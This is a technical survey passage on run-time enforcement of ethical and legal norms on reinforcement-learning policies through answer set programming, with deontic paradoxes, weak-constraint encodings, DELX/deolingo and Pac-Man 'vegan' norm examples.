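# Enforcing norms on reinforcement learning policies at run time using logic programming

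## Learned policies, norms and answer set programs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties depending on what happens, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state the agent can be in. Such policies play games, steer robots and drive cars, and their designers often want them to respect ethical, legal or social norms as well. One way to achieve this is run-time enforcement, which leaves the learned policy unchanged and adds a logic program. While the agent operates, this program checks or plans its next actions and replaces those that would break a norm. Logicians at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, have done much of the work on this method since 2021.

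Norms usually need to be enforced at run time when they are adopted after the policy has been trained. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to follow every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed, which the rules don't forbid. The operator might then adopt a norm that the car may overtake a cyclist only when it is safe, and at a reasonable speed. The usual remedy is to change the rewards and retrain the policy, which can be expensive. It can also be slow, which is worse because the car is on the road in the meantime.

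Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues pointed out in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that once ethical values are part of the learning process, even a small change in their definition means training a new policy from scratch. Normative restraining bolts, a training method that punishes the agent for violating norms, also require retraining after every update of the norms (AIhub, *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, 2025). Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) object that earlier work on planning with norms ignored that norms change.

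How useful it is to enforce norms at run time depends on how long retraining takes. Adam and Eiter concede that for their running example, a small board game, a new policy would be ready in reasonable time, so the game illustrates the method but does not show that it is needed. They also present the method as an interim solution that keeps the agent working until a policy trained on the new norms is available.

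### States, policies and Q-values

To reason about what an agent will do next, a logic program needs a model of the environment. Adam and Eiter use a transition system, a tuple T = (S, A, R, s₀), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and s₀ is the initial state. R(s, a) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The environment is deterministic if R(s, a) never contains more than one state, and nondeterministic otherwise. A trajectory is an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₁ s₁ a₂ s₂ …, in which each state can follow from the previous state and action. The same sequence of actions from s₀ can produce different trajectories only in a nondeterministic environment.

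R lists the possible successors but not their probabilities, so a planner that uses only R can check whether a violation could happen but not how often it would. The Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, includes these probabilities. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) defines it with a function Pr(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a.

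The running example, Gardener, can be deterministic or nondeterministic. The agent has to reach a target cell on a grid as quickly as possible, moving one cell north, east, south or west at each step. It cannot pass through walls, and it kills any plant or frog it steps on. Plants stay where they are, but frogs move at every time step in any of the same four directions. A board with only plants is therefore deterministic, and adding a single frog makes it nondeterministic. On open ground, a frog has four possible moves at each step, so it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences of moves over three steps.

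In Gardener, the agent receives a large reward during training for reaching the target and a small penalty for each move. Neither depends on plants or frogs, so the trained agent walks over them when they lie on the short route.

Formally, a policy is a function π from states to actions. A common way of learning one is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one number, the Q-value Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. After each action during training, the agent shifts the corresponding entry towards the reward it has just received plus the best value the table currently holds for the new state. It also takes a random action now and then, so as to try things the table does not yet favour. Once training is over, the policy picks the action with the highest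 entry:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Now take one state in Gardener. The target lies two cells to the north, there is a plant in the cell between, and there is a wall to the west. Say that training has left these (invented) values in the table:

| Action | Q-value | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| north | 7.9 | 1 |
| east | 5.8 | 2 |
| south | 5.5 | 3 |
| west | 2.1 | 4 |

The policy picks north and kills the plant. If a norm against killing is added and rules out north, the function π can't help to find a replacement, because it gives only north for this state. The table also ranks the other actions, with east second and south third, so an outside component can replace north with the highest-ranked action that the norm permits. This is why Adam and Eiter's framework requires a ranking of actions. The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues also relies on a ranking, because it removes forbidden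 actions before the policy chooses, and the policy must be able to choose from those that remain.

Adam and Eiter suggest passing the Q-table's ranking of actions to the logic program in ordinal form, which omits the differences between Q-values. Choosing east instead of north lowers expected reward by 2.1, while choosing south instead of east lowers it by only 0.3, yet each is one place in the ranking. Q-values also assume that the agent follows its policy afterwards. If a norm is going to intervene again two steps later, the estimate for east may be too high, and the table doesn't show this.

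A table with an entry for every state is practical only when there are few states. For the arcade game Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues instead used a formula that computes Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from the agent to some object. Training adjusts the weights. The formula still returns a number for each action, so the actions can still be ranked.

### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions

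Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and related notions. Its best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, extends ordinary logic with three operators: O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permissible". O alone would do, since it defines the other two:

F(p) = O(¬p)

P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

Let p stand for "the car overtakes a cyclist at high speed". The operator's new norm is F(p), a prohibition on p, which is the same as an obligation that p not happen. By definition, P(p), the permission of p, is ¬F(p), so anything no norm forbids is permitted. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) calls this weak permission and distinguishes it from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows something as an exception to a prohibition.

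Norms differ from most other constraints in that an agent can break them, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) observe in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. The agent in Gardener cannot walk through a wall, but it can walk over a plant even though it ought not to. In the logic, p therefore does not follow from O(p). If O(p) and ¬p both hold, the result is a violation rather than a contradiction, so one can still reason about what the agent should do next.

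The distinction matters in practice because sometimes every available action breaks a norm. Neufeld and van Berkel describe a simulated taxi that is obliged to be at the destination whenever it has a passenger. When it picks up a passenger, no action can satisfy this obligation. A program that treated the norm as a hard constraint would reject all of the taxi's actions.

What the taxi needs is some guidance for the case in which it is already in breach, and Neufeld and van Berkel supply it with a second norm: if the taxi is not at the destination although it ought to be, it must head towards it. Deontic logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when the agent violates another. The stock example is Forrester's paradox, about a man called Smith. Smith must not murder Jones. If he does murder Jones, he must do so gently. Smith does murder Jones. The conclusion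 one wants is that he ought to be gentle about it, while the murder itself remains forbidden. Under a hard constraint the demand for gentleness would be idle, since the only cases in which it applies are cases the constraint has already thrown out. (Standard Deontic Logic has serious trouble with such examples too; how to encode them is a matter for the rules in which one writes the norms.)

Adam and Eiter read all norms, such as "do not kill", as maintenance norms. An agent fulfils such a norm if it complies at every time point, and violates it otherwise. Under this definition, an agent that steps on a plant at its third move has violated the norm for the whole run, whether it then kills nothing else or twenty frogs. Adam and Eiter therefore attach a penalty to each violation, and their correction of the policy, which they call a policy fix, aims to minimise the sum of future penalties.

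### A six-line answer set program

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which one describes a problem by rules and leaves the search for solutions to a general-purpose solver. A rule has the form

a₁ | … | aₗ ← b₁, …, bₘ, not c₁, …, not cₙ

and means: if all the b's are true and there is no evidence for any of the c's, then at least one of the a's is true. The part to the left of the arrow is the head, the part to the right is the body. In program text the arrow becomes ":-". Here is the Gardener state from above, with the plant to the north and the wall to the west:

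```
free(north). free(east). free(south). plant(north).
go(north) | go(east) | go(south) | go(west).
kill :- go(X), plant(X).
:- go(X), not free(X).
:~ kill. [1@2]
:~ go(east). [1@1]   :~ go(south). [2@1]
```

The program opens with facts, which are rules without a body. They state that three of the neighbouring cells are free and that the northern one has a plant in it. The line with the vertical bars is a disjunctive rule that lists the possible actions, and each choice gives the solver a candidate to examine. The rule for `kill` then derives a killing if the chosen action goes to a cell with a plant in it. Before solving, the system replaces the variable X with every constant that fits, a step called grounding.

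The next rule is a constraint, which is a rule without a head. It eliminates every candidate that makes its body true, here any move into a cell that is not free. `not` is default negation, so `not free(west)` holds because nothing in the program yields `free(west)`, and the program doesn't have to state that the west is blocked. ASP also has an explicit negation, closer to that of classical logic, which requires the program to derive that something is false. Default negation fits norms fairly well because an action is weakly permitted when no rule forbids it.

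A set M of atoms (`kill`, `go(east)` and the like) is an answer set if it satisfies every rule of the grounded program whose body is true in M, and no smaller set contained in M satisfies all of those same rules. The second condition excludes atoms that have no support. For example, a candidate with both `go(north)` and `go(east)` fails because one of the two is enough to satisfy the disjunctive rule. A candidate in which the agent goes east and `kill` is true also fails if no rule requires `kill`.

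The constraint eliminates west, one of the four guesses. The other three give one answer set each, and the weak constraints, the lines that begin with `:~`, decide between them. A candidate may violate a weak constraint by making the constraint's body true, but this adds a penalty. In `[1@2]`, the penalty has weight 1 at level 2. (Hatschka and colleagues use another solver, DLV, and write this as `[1:2]`.) The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level and uses the lower level only to break ties.

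| Answer set, apart from the facts | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| go(north), kill | 1 | 0 |
| go(east) | 0 | 1 |
| go(south) | 0 | 2 |

East is optimal. North has the lowest penalty at level 1, where the weights come from the policy's ranking, but it is the only answer set with a penalty at level 2. East and south tie at level 2, and the policy ranks east above south.

No weight at level 1 can make up for a violation at level 2. If going east had a penalty of 100 and going south 200, the solver would still choose east. Putting all the penalties on the same level would let reward and compliance compete, but the result would then depend heavily on the weights. With `kill` at `[1@1]`, north and east would both have a penalty of 1, and the solver could return either. Someone has to choose how long a detour is worth taking to avoid killing a plant, because the formalism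 does not determine this.

The weak constraint is useful when the agent cannot avoid breaking the norm. Replacing `:~ kill. [1@2]` with the hard constraint `:- kill.` does not change the answer in this example, which is still east. But if the agent is in a corridor where only the northern cell is free, the program with the hard constraint has no answer set, while the program with the weak constraint has exactly one, in which the agent goes north and the violation is recorded as a penalty of 1.

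Everything above concerns a single move. To cover sequences of actions, a program can give each atom a time argument, so that `go(east)` becomes `go(east,1)`, and add rules for how each state follows from the one before. Its answer sets then describe sequences of actions. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys this use of ASP to compute plans that transform a given state of the world into another.

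### Pac-Man, vegan and vegetarian

Gardener is a teaching example, but nearly all the work in this area uses a version of Pac-Man that the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for its introductory AI course. Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets for 10 points each. He loses 1 point every time step. He gains 500 points for clearing the maze, and loses 500 points and the game if he runs into a ghost. When he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), the scared state lasts 40 frames and the ghosts move at half speed.

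Neufeld and colleagues used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Pac-Man may go in any of the four directions or stop. The ghosts' wandering makes the game nondeterministic and means that Pac-Man can eat a ghost by accident, when the two happen to move into the same cell. The highest possible score is 2170, or 1370 without eating ghosts. The other 800 points, more than a third of the maximum, come from eating both ghosts twice, once for each power pellet. An agent trained on the score therefore has a strong incentive to hunt ghosts, which makes the game a fair test of a norm that forbids it.

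That norm comes from the 2018 work on policy orchestration, where the agent had to learn the desired behaviour, not eating ghosts, from examples. Neufeld and colleagues turned it into an explicit prohibition, F(eat(pacman, ghost)), and named it the "vegan" norm. The same ban follows from a duty of "benevolence" in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), which puts Pac-Man on a 5 by 3 grid with a single ghost.

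The "vegetarian" norm allows Pac-Man to eat ghosts of only one colour, but the original papers differ on which. Neufeld and colleagues allow him to eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Hatschka and colleagues follow them and explain that the orange ghost counts as cheese. Adam and Eiter allow only the blue ghost, and their results match their definition, so the difference is not a typo. On the 20 by 11 maze, their agent ate about 0.8 blue ghosts per game under the norm and practically none of the other colour, whereas Neufeld and colleagues' agent averaged 0.79 orange ghosts per game and ate no blue ones over 1000 games. The swap may have started with an ambiguous parenthesis that introduces the variant in the 2021 paper, "only blue ghosts in the vegetarian version".

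The ghosts' colours can also confuse readers. *Low-complexity modular policies* describes how all ghosts in the arcade game turn blue once Pac-Man can eat them. But in the papers on norms, "the blue ghost" means one particular ghost whose own colour is blue, whether or not it is scared.

With two ghosts that both move at random, the swap should barely change how hard the norm is to follow, and readers can compare the results by exchanging the columns. Adam and Eiter also tested a larger maze with four ghosts, where the wording matters because their norm protects three ghosts and a ban on eating the blue ghost would protect only one.

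## Writing norms as logic programs

The Gardener program had a single norm, which one weak constraint on `kill` could express. Larger sets of norms have exceptions, priorities and duties that arise only after a breach. Although deontic logic is the obvious way to write these down, Standard Deontic Logic gives wrong answers in some simple cases. Logicians call such cases deontic paradoxes, although many are only puzzles or dilemmas, and use them to test new systems. Hatschka and colleagues worked through several of them to develop their encoding of norms in answer set programming.

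### Three deontic paradoxes

Standard Deontic Logic adds one rule and two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- RND: if φ is a theorem, then O(φ) is a theorem.
- KD: O(φ → ψ) → (O(φ) → O(ψ))
- DD: O(φ) → ¬O(¬φ)

RND and KD together give the derived rule RMD: if φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is O(φ) → O(ψ). Anything that an obligatory act logically implies is therefore also obligatory.

RMD causes Ross's paradox. Suppose you ought to mail a letter. Mailing it implies mailing it or burning it, so you ought to mail it or burn it, and you could satisfy that obligation by burning the letter.

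In Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child urgently needs to go to the hospital. Most people would say the child comes first. In Standard Deontic Logic, the two obligations contradict each other because she cannot fulfil both, and by DD the contradiction makes everything obligatory.

The fence scenario has three rules for a cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner who has put up a fence anyway ought to have a white one. But a white fence is a fence, so by RMD the owner ought to have a fence, which DD makes inconsistent with the ban. The seaside permission cannot lift the ban because Standard Deontic Logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion.

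### A core that guesses the obligations

All of Hatschka and colleagues' encodings share a core of eleven rules. `O(X)` means that X is obligatory, `F(X)` that it is forbidden, and `Do(X)` that the agent chooses to do it. The `act(X)` facts list what the program should reason about, which can include states of affairs such as having a white fence. A minus sign is explicit negation, and `[1:2]` corresponds to `[1@2]` in the Gardener program.

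```
O(X)  | -O(X)  :- act(X).     % guess: is X obligatory?
F(X)  | -F(X)  :- act(X).     % guess: is X forbidden?
Do(X) | -Do(X) :- act(X).     % guess: does the agent do X?
:- O(X), F(X).                % never obligatory and forbidden
:- F(X), Do(X).               % nothing forbidden gets done
-Dia(X) :- -Do(X), act(X).    % X is no option if the agent won't do it
:- O(X), -Dia(X).             % what is obligatory must be an option
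:- Do(X), -Dia(X).            % so must whatever the agent does
Happens(X) :- Do(X).          % also used for outside events
:~ O(X). [1:1]                % each obligation costs 1
:~ F(X). [1:1]                % each prohibition costs 1
```

For a single action X, the three guesses give eight combinations, and the hard constraints eliminate four. In the remaining four, X is obligatory and the agent does it; X is forbidden and the agent doesn't do it; or X is neither, and the agent either does it or doesn't. The two weak constraints at the end favour answer sets without obligations or prohibitions, so that the solver doesn't add ones the norms don't require.

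A norm enters as another weak constraint at a higher level. For Ross's letter, the program adds `act(mail)`, `act(burn)` and

```
:~ -O(mail). [1:2]
```

which penalises every answer set in which mailing the letter is not obligatory. The candidates compare as follows, leaving burning aside:

| Guess about mailing | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory, and the agent mails | 0 | 1 |
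| forbidden, and the agent does not mail | 1 | 1 |
| neither, and the agent mails | 1 | 0 |
| neither, and the agent does not mail | 1 | 0 |

The top row is preferred because level 2 takes precedence. Burning the letter never becomes obligatory, since that would add a penalty at level 1 without reducing any other. Two optimal answer sets remain, one in which the agent only mails the letter and one in which she also burns it. Adding the constraint `:- Do(mail), Do(burn).` removes the second.

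In deontic logic, O(mail) together with a failure to mail is an ordinary violation. That combination never occurs in an answer set of this core, because the agent must carry out every obligation that the program derives. A breach instead appears as a penalty for an obligation that the program did *not* derive. If a constraint `:- Do(mail).` records that the agent has no stamps, the top row of the table disappears and every remaining answer set has a penalty of 1 at level 2. The best ones contain `-O(mail)`, which literally means that the agent has no duty to mail the letter, so only the penalty shows that there was one.

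Plato's dilemma is encoded in the same way. One weak constraint at level 3 penalises the absence of a duty to help the child in an emergency, another at level 2 penalises the absence of a duty to meet the friend, and a hard constraint prevents the woman from doing both. The solver returns a single optimal answer set, in which she must help the child. Breaking the promise incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2, and the conflict does not make everything obligatory.

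Hatschka and colleagues deliberately depart from Standard Deontic Logic in the core, because that logic's axioms produce the paradoxes. They keep DD, the constraint against `O(X)` and `F(X)` together, but have no counterpart to RMD that extends an obligation to whatever the obligatory action entails. If running entails moving, one writes `Do(move) :- Do(run).` An agent obliged to run will then move, but the program does not derive an obligation to move.

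### Weak constraints for six kinds of obligation

From the paradoxes, Hatschka and colleagues extracted a table of patterns. Prohibitions follow the same patterns, with `F` in place of `O`.

| Kind of obligation | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -O(o). [w:l]` |
| Conditional | `:~ -O(o), condition. [w:l]` |
| Disjunction | `:~ -O(o1), …, -O(on). [w:l]` |
| Conjunction | `:~ not Conj. [w:l]` with `Conj :- O(o1), …, O(on).` |
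| With an exception | `:~ -O(o), not Exception. [1:2]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -Do(o1), -O(o2). [1:2]` |

A conditional obligation, such as wearing a suit at a formal event, incurs a penalty only when its condition holds. For a disjunction, such as bringing dessert or salad, the penalty applies only if neither is obligatory. Making both obligatory would incur a higher penalty at level 1 than making one obligatory, so the solver finds two optimal answer sets, one with dessert and the other with salad. The program therefore represents the obligation to "bring dessert or salad" only as these two alternatives.

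The rule for `Conj` gives credit only when both obligations are fulfilled, whereas two separate regular obligations would give credit for fulfilling just one. If one part of a conjunction is impossible, the solver drops the other as well, because a lone obligation incurs a penalty of 1 at level 1 and avoids no penalty at the level above. This suits a duty such as taking both halves of a two-part medicine, but would be a bad way to encode "feed the cat and water the plants".

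The contrary-to-duty pattern uses `-Do(o1)` to make o2 obligatory if the agent does not do o1. Writing such a duty as an exception, as in "there may be a fence if it is white", would be a mistake because it makes a white fence acceptable, when in the scenario it is only the least bad kind of fence. But the pattern applies whenever the agent does not do o1, even if o1 was never a duty. Hatschka and colleagues therefore had to apply the seaside exception twice in the fence scenario, once to the ban on fences and once to the requirement for white paint. Otherwise the program would have required a white fence at a seaside cottage, where any fence is allowed. Repeating the exception is little work with two norms, but the second copy would be easy to forget in a long legal code.

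### From preferences to levels

Before solving, someone has to decide which norms take priority. The method begins with classifying each norm as one of the six kinds and listing the actions that exclude each other. This depends on context: one can usually browse the internet while watching a film, but perhaps not on an old smartphone. The next step is to state which obligation is more important wherever two of them can conflict, and a simple procedure turns these statements into levels:

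1. Draw a directed graph with one vertex for each obligation and an edge from O′ to O whenever O′ is more important than O. The graph must not contain a cycle.
2. Find the sinks, the obligations with no outgoing edge, and assign them level 2. Level 1 belongs to the common core.
3. Remove the sinks, assign level 3 to the new sinks, and continue until no obligations are left.

An obligation's level is 2 plus the length of the longest chain of less important obligations below it. Obligations of equal importance can share a vertex.

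Hatschka and colleagues applied this to a set of norms for Pac-Man that they call "weak vegan":

- O1: do not eat the blue ghost.
- O2: do not eat the orange ghost, unless a ghost has already been eaten.
- O3: after eating a ghost, stop for one move.

O1 is a regular obligation and O2 has an exception. O3 resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation but isn't quite one, since eating the orange ghost after an earlier ghost breaks no norm and still requires a stop. O1 and O2 conflict when Pac-Man is stuck between the two ghosts and has to eat one. O1 and O3 conflict when stopping after a meal would let the blue ghost run into him. O2 and O3 cannot conflict, because the exception to O2 applies once Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. Protecting the blue ghost has priority, so the graph has edges from O1 to both O2 and O3. O2 and O3 are the sinks and get level 2. Removing them leaves only O1, which gets level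 3.

```
:~ -F(eat(blue_ghost)). [1:3]
:~ -F(eat(orange_ghost)), not Exception. [1:2]
:~ -O(stop), Do(eat(blue_ghost)). [1:2]
:~ -O(stop), Do(eat(orange_ghost)). [1:2]
```

O3 needs two constraints, one for each ghost. `Exception` records that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. An answer set describes only the current move, so the surrounding software has to add `Exception` again at each later move.

Hatschka and colleagues expect the method to transfer easily to other solvers. It needs one change for clingo, the solver whose notation the Gardener program used. Clingo counts identical penalties only once unless they have different labels, so an agent that incurred two penalties of `[1@2]` would get a total penalty of 1 instead of 2. Writing them as `[1@2,o2]` and `[1@2,o3]` makes both count.

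Pac-Man's actions are moves such as north or east, and eating a ghost is a result of moving, so the four constraints don't yet determine where he should go. Further rules therefore derive prohibitions on moves from the prohibition on eating a ghost. If eating the blue ghost is forbidden and the ghost is scared and close by to the east, then going east must be forbidden too. Other rules cover the other directions and the orange ghost. Under another constraint, stopping and the four directions can't all be forbidden at once. When Pac-Man is cornered, the solver must therefore drop a prohibition on eating, and the levels determine which one. The programs that Hatschka and colleagues actually ran omit the `eat` actions and directly forbid moves towards scared ghosts.

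Hatschka and colleagues name the length of these encodings as a main limitation, because intricate norms can lead to large programs and even simple ones, such as "don't eat the ghost", can take many weak constraints. They suggest separate software that would work out which actions fulfil an obligation.

### When levels are too coarse

An obligation at a higher level outweighs any number of obligations below it. Sometimes that is wrong. Suppose a major duty conflicts with three minor ones, and the major duty is more important than any single minor duty but not more important than all three together. No assignment of levels expresses this, so all four obligations have to share a level and differ in weight:

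```
:~ -O(o1). [k:l]    :~ -O(o2). [k:l]    :~ -O(o3). [k:l]
:~ -O(o).  [3k:l]
```

If the agent fulfils the major duty o and neglects the three minor duties, each of weight k, the penalty is 3k. Fulfilling the minor duties and neglecting o also gives a penalty of 3k, so the solver may return either option. For the minor duties to prevail, o needs a weight below 3k. With k = 2 and a weight of 5 for o, neglecting all three minor duties gives a penalty of 6 and neglecting o gives a penalty of 5, so the minor duties prevail. If only two minor duties are at stake, neglecting them gives a penalty of 4, so the major duty prevails.

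Levels only require ranking obligations by importance, whereas weights require someone to justify specific numbers, such as 5 rather than 7. These numbers also affect every other obligation at the same level, including those unrelated to the conflict. Hatschka and colleagues point out that their method makes all obligations comparable, through either levels or weights. This caused no trouble in their examples, but some sets of norms may contain duties that nobody can rank against each other. For those, they suggest solvers with other ways of selecting answer sets, such as asprin, which extends the clasp solver.

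### Obligations that survive their violation

*Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) proposes a language, DELX, that can represent violated obligations. DELX adds obligations and prohibitions to equilibrium logic, a logical account of answer set programming. For each atom p, the program also has the atoms Op (p is obligatory) and Fp (p is forbidden), and none of the three implies another. An answer set can contain both Op and ¬p, which means that the agent has violated the obligation.

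This requires a weaker version of the axiom DD. In Standard Deontic Logic, Op and Fp can never hold together. In DELX, they are inconsistent only if the program has no information about whether p is true:

⊥ ← Op ∧ Fp ∧ not p ∧ not ¬p

Cabalar and colleagues start from a stricter version of the fence scenario, in which a cottage by the sea *must* have a fence. If we know only that the cottage is by the sea, a fence is both obligatory and forbidden, and the program has no answer set. If we add that there is a fence, the program has an answer set in which the fence violates the ban, the ban remains in force, and the fence must be white. If we add instead that there is no fence, the program also has an answer set, and the owner has violated the duty to have one.

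With the permissive rule for the seaside ("there may be a fence"), the ban becomes a *default prohibition*, one that holds unless the program derives an explicit permission. In deolingo, the solver that Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo* (2025), built for DELX, the scenario looks like this:

```
&default_prohibition{fence}.
&permitted{fence} :- sea.
&obligatory{white} :- &violated_prohibition{fence}.
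fence :- white.
fence.   sea.
```

The output lists the fence and the sea as facts, the fence as permitted, and no obligations. Without the fact `sea`, the fence is forbidden and must be white. The seaside exception appears only once here, because the fence has to be white only when it violates the prohibition, and by the sea there is no prohibition. A fine is just as easy to add: if a fence is forbidden and there is one, the owner must pay. In some other deontic approaches, the ban no longer holds once there is a fence, which leaves no basis for the fine. Cabalar and colleagues refer to this as the drowning problem. Hatschka and colleagues' core has a similar weakness. It never derives an obligation that the agent breaks, so a fine in their encoding has to refer directly to what the agent did.

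DELX also distinguishes a *violated* obligation, where the program can show that p is false, from a *non-fulfilled* one, where it simply cannot show that p is true. Neufeld and van Berkel's taxi example relies on non-fulfilled obligations. The taxi has a default obligation to be at the destination with a passenger on board, and a duty to head there while that obligation is non-fulfilled. In an emergency, the taxi must be at a safe place, or head towards one if it is not there yet, and it may be somewhere other than the destination. This permission defeats the default obligation, so a taxi in a hurricane no longer has a duty to reach the passenger's hotel. Rules of the form "X counts as Y" define the remaining concepts. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and being at home counts as being safe unless there is a flood risk. Because non-fulfilled obligations stay in the answer set, the software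 around the solver can count the violations that each action would cause.

Deolingo translates its input into an ordinary clingo program, so users can add norms to an existing clingo application. If they annotate the rules with sentences, deolingo can also explain its conclusions, for instance that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea. For a large set of norms, the `--weak` option may be just as useful. Normally, a genuine dilemma leaves the program with no answer set and no explanation of the cause. With `--weak`, deolingo turns the weakened axiom into a weak constraint and reports which atom is both obligatory and forbidden.

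DELX is less expressive than a full modal logic. In DELX, O(φ ∨ ψ) means Oφ ∨ Oψ, so one cannot express a duty to bring dessert or salad without making one of the two obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues handle disjunctions the same way. DELX also does not rank conflicting duties by number. A permission can override an obligation, as in the taxi example, but if two obligations remain in conflict, something outside the logic has to choose between them.

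### Defeasible deontic logic on an ASP solver

Governatori's *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2024) instead implements a logic designed to handle exceptions. Defeasible deontic logic has strict rules, defeasible rules such as "birds usually fly", and defeaters, which block a conclusion without establishing its opposite, as when the bird turns out to be a penguin. The logic can therefore express priorities between norms without penalties. The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues originally used this logic with a dedicated theorem prover, SPINdle.

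According to Cabalar and Moar, Governatori's system uses answer set programming (ASP) only as a back end, and users still write norms in defeasible deontic logic. This is convenient for people whose norms are already in that language, but less so for those who want to add norms to an existing ASP program. Cabalar and Moar built deolingo for the second case.

### Planning to break a rule

All the encodings so far treat a violation as something to avoid if possible. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) considers agents that break rules deliberately, for example on a rescue mission. It builds on the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008. An AOPL policy consists of statements that an action is permitted, not permitted, obligatory or not obligatory under certain conditions. The word "normally" marks a rule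 that can have exceptions, and `prefer` states which of two such rules overrides the other. A strict rule has no exceptions, but the agent can still break it.

Tummala and Inclezan label every rule and add statements of the form `penalty(r, p) if cond`, which means that breaking rule r incurs a penalty of p points if the condition holds. In their traffic example, the penalty for speeding is 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more. Penalties apply at each time step in which the car does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

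The ASP program then searches for a plan that reaches the goal, using two weak constraints, one on the total penalty and one on the total time. In non-emergency mode, the penalty has the higher level. In emergency mode, time has. For one trip across a small town the two modes gave these plans:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-emergency | six steps, including a stop for a school bus | 0 | 67 |
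| emergency | four steps, past a "Do not enter" sign and speeding throughout | 15 | 30 |

If minimizing time is placed at the higher priority level, an agent in an emergency would run over a pedestrian to save a moment. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a very high penalty, such as 50 points, and add a hard constraint against any plan that incurs it. For cases like the trolley problem, in which every option harms someone, the operator can replace the hard constraint with a weak constraint at level 3.

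In one emergency scenario, the car approaches a crossing at 85 mph, where the limit is 25 mph, and then stops for pedestrians. The policy has a rule about stopping for pedestrians and a rule about speeding, but none about speeding towards people, so the plan is optimal under this policy.

A missing penalty creates a similar gap, because the 2025 program counts a violation only if the policy contains a penalty for the broken rule. If a norm's author forgets the penalty, breaking the norm adds no points. In an early outline of the framework, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, Tummala (2023) asked whether actions without an encoded penalty should get a default one. The points also put all offences on a single scale, as the weights of Hatschka and colleagues do. Tummala and Inclezan want to work with ethics experts on how to set the points.

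They prefer AOPL to hand-written weak constraints because existing tools can check an AOPL policy for contradictions and gaps, and because the labels show which rules the agent broke. The tools are a real advantage, but the labels are less of one, since an author can also add labels to ordinary weak constraints, as their own translation into ASP does.

AOPL also leaves the policy's author to write the rules that link obligations to permissions. Without them, AOPL doesn't assume that an action is "not permitted" whenever there is an obligation not to do it, and an action can be both obligatory and not permitted. Hatschka and colleagues' core excludes this combination through its constraint against having both `O(X)` and `F(X)`.

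The agent plans its whole route from a description of the town and does not use a learned policy. With six possible speeds, the solver needed about 4 to 6 seconds per plan on average, and with eleven speeds about 13 to 19 seconds. Excluding actions that the car could not physically carry out reduced the time to between 3 and 6 seconds across all the scenarios. That is fast enough for planning before a journey, but too slow for replacing an action while the car is moving.

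### Duties to keep a condition true

Hatschka and colleagues state another limitation, which concerns duties about a condition rather than an action. Their example is "See to it that the child stays dry." An agent that only refrains from getting the child wet may still fail, because it might rain. To comply, it may have to keep the child indoors when rain is on the way, even though going outside is not itself forbidden and doesn't immediately make anyone wet. The common core assigns obligations to actions, so for a duty about a condition, whoever writes the norms has to find every action that could lead to a violation, directly or indirectly, and write a rule for it.

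AOPL has time steps, but its obligations also apply only to actions. DELX can express an obligation that a condition hold, such as the taxi's duty to be at a safe place, but it has no notion of time, so the program can only check whether the condition holds now. Neufeld and van Berkel work around this by manually adding a norm that a taxi not yet at a safe place must head towards one. This works in a town where "towards" has a clear meaning, but an equivalent for a child and the weather would be hard to find.

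Hatschka and colleagues recommend combining answer set programming with temporal logic for such norms. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) has since done this for DELX by merging it with temporal equilibrium logic, the basis of temporal answer set programming. Deolingo does not yet support the temporal version, which Cabalar and Moar plan to add next.

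## Checking one action at a time

The simplest way to combine a set of norms with a learned policy is to remove the forbidden actions just before the policy chooses one. The normative supervisor, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Two later systems keep its design but use an answer set solver instead of the prover.

### A filter in front of the policy

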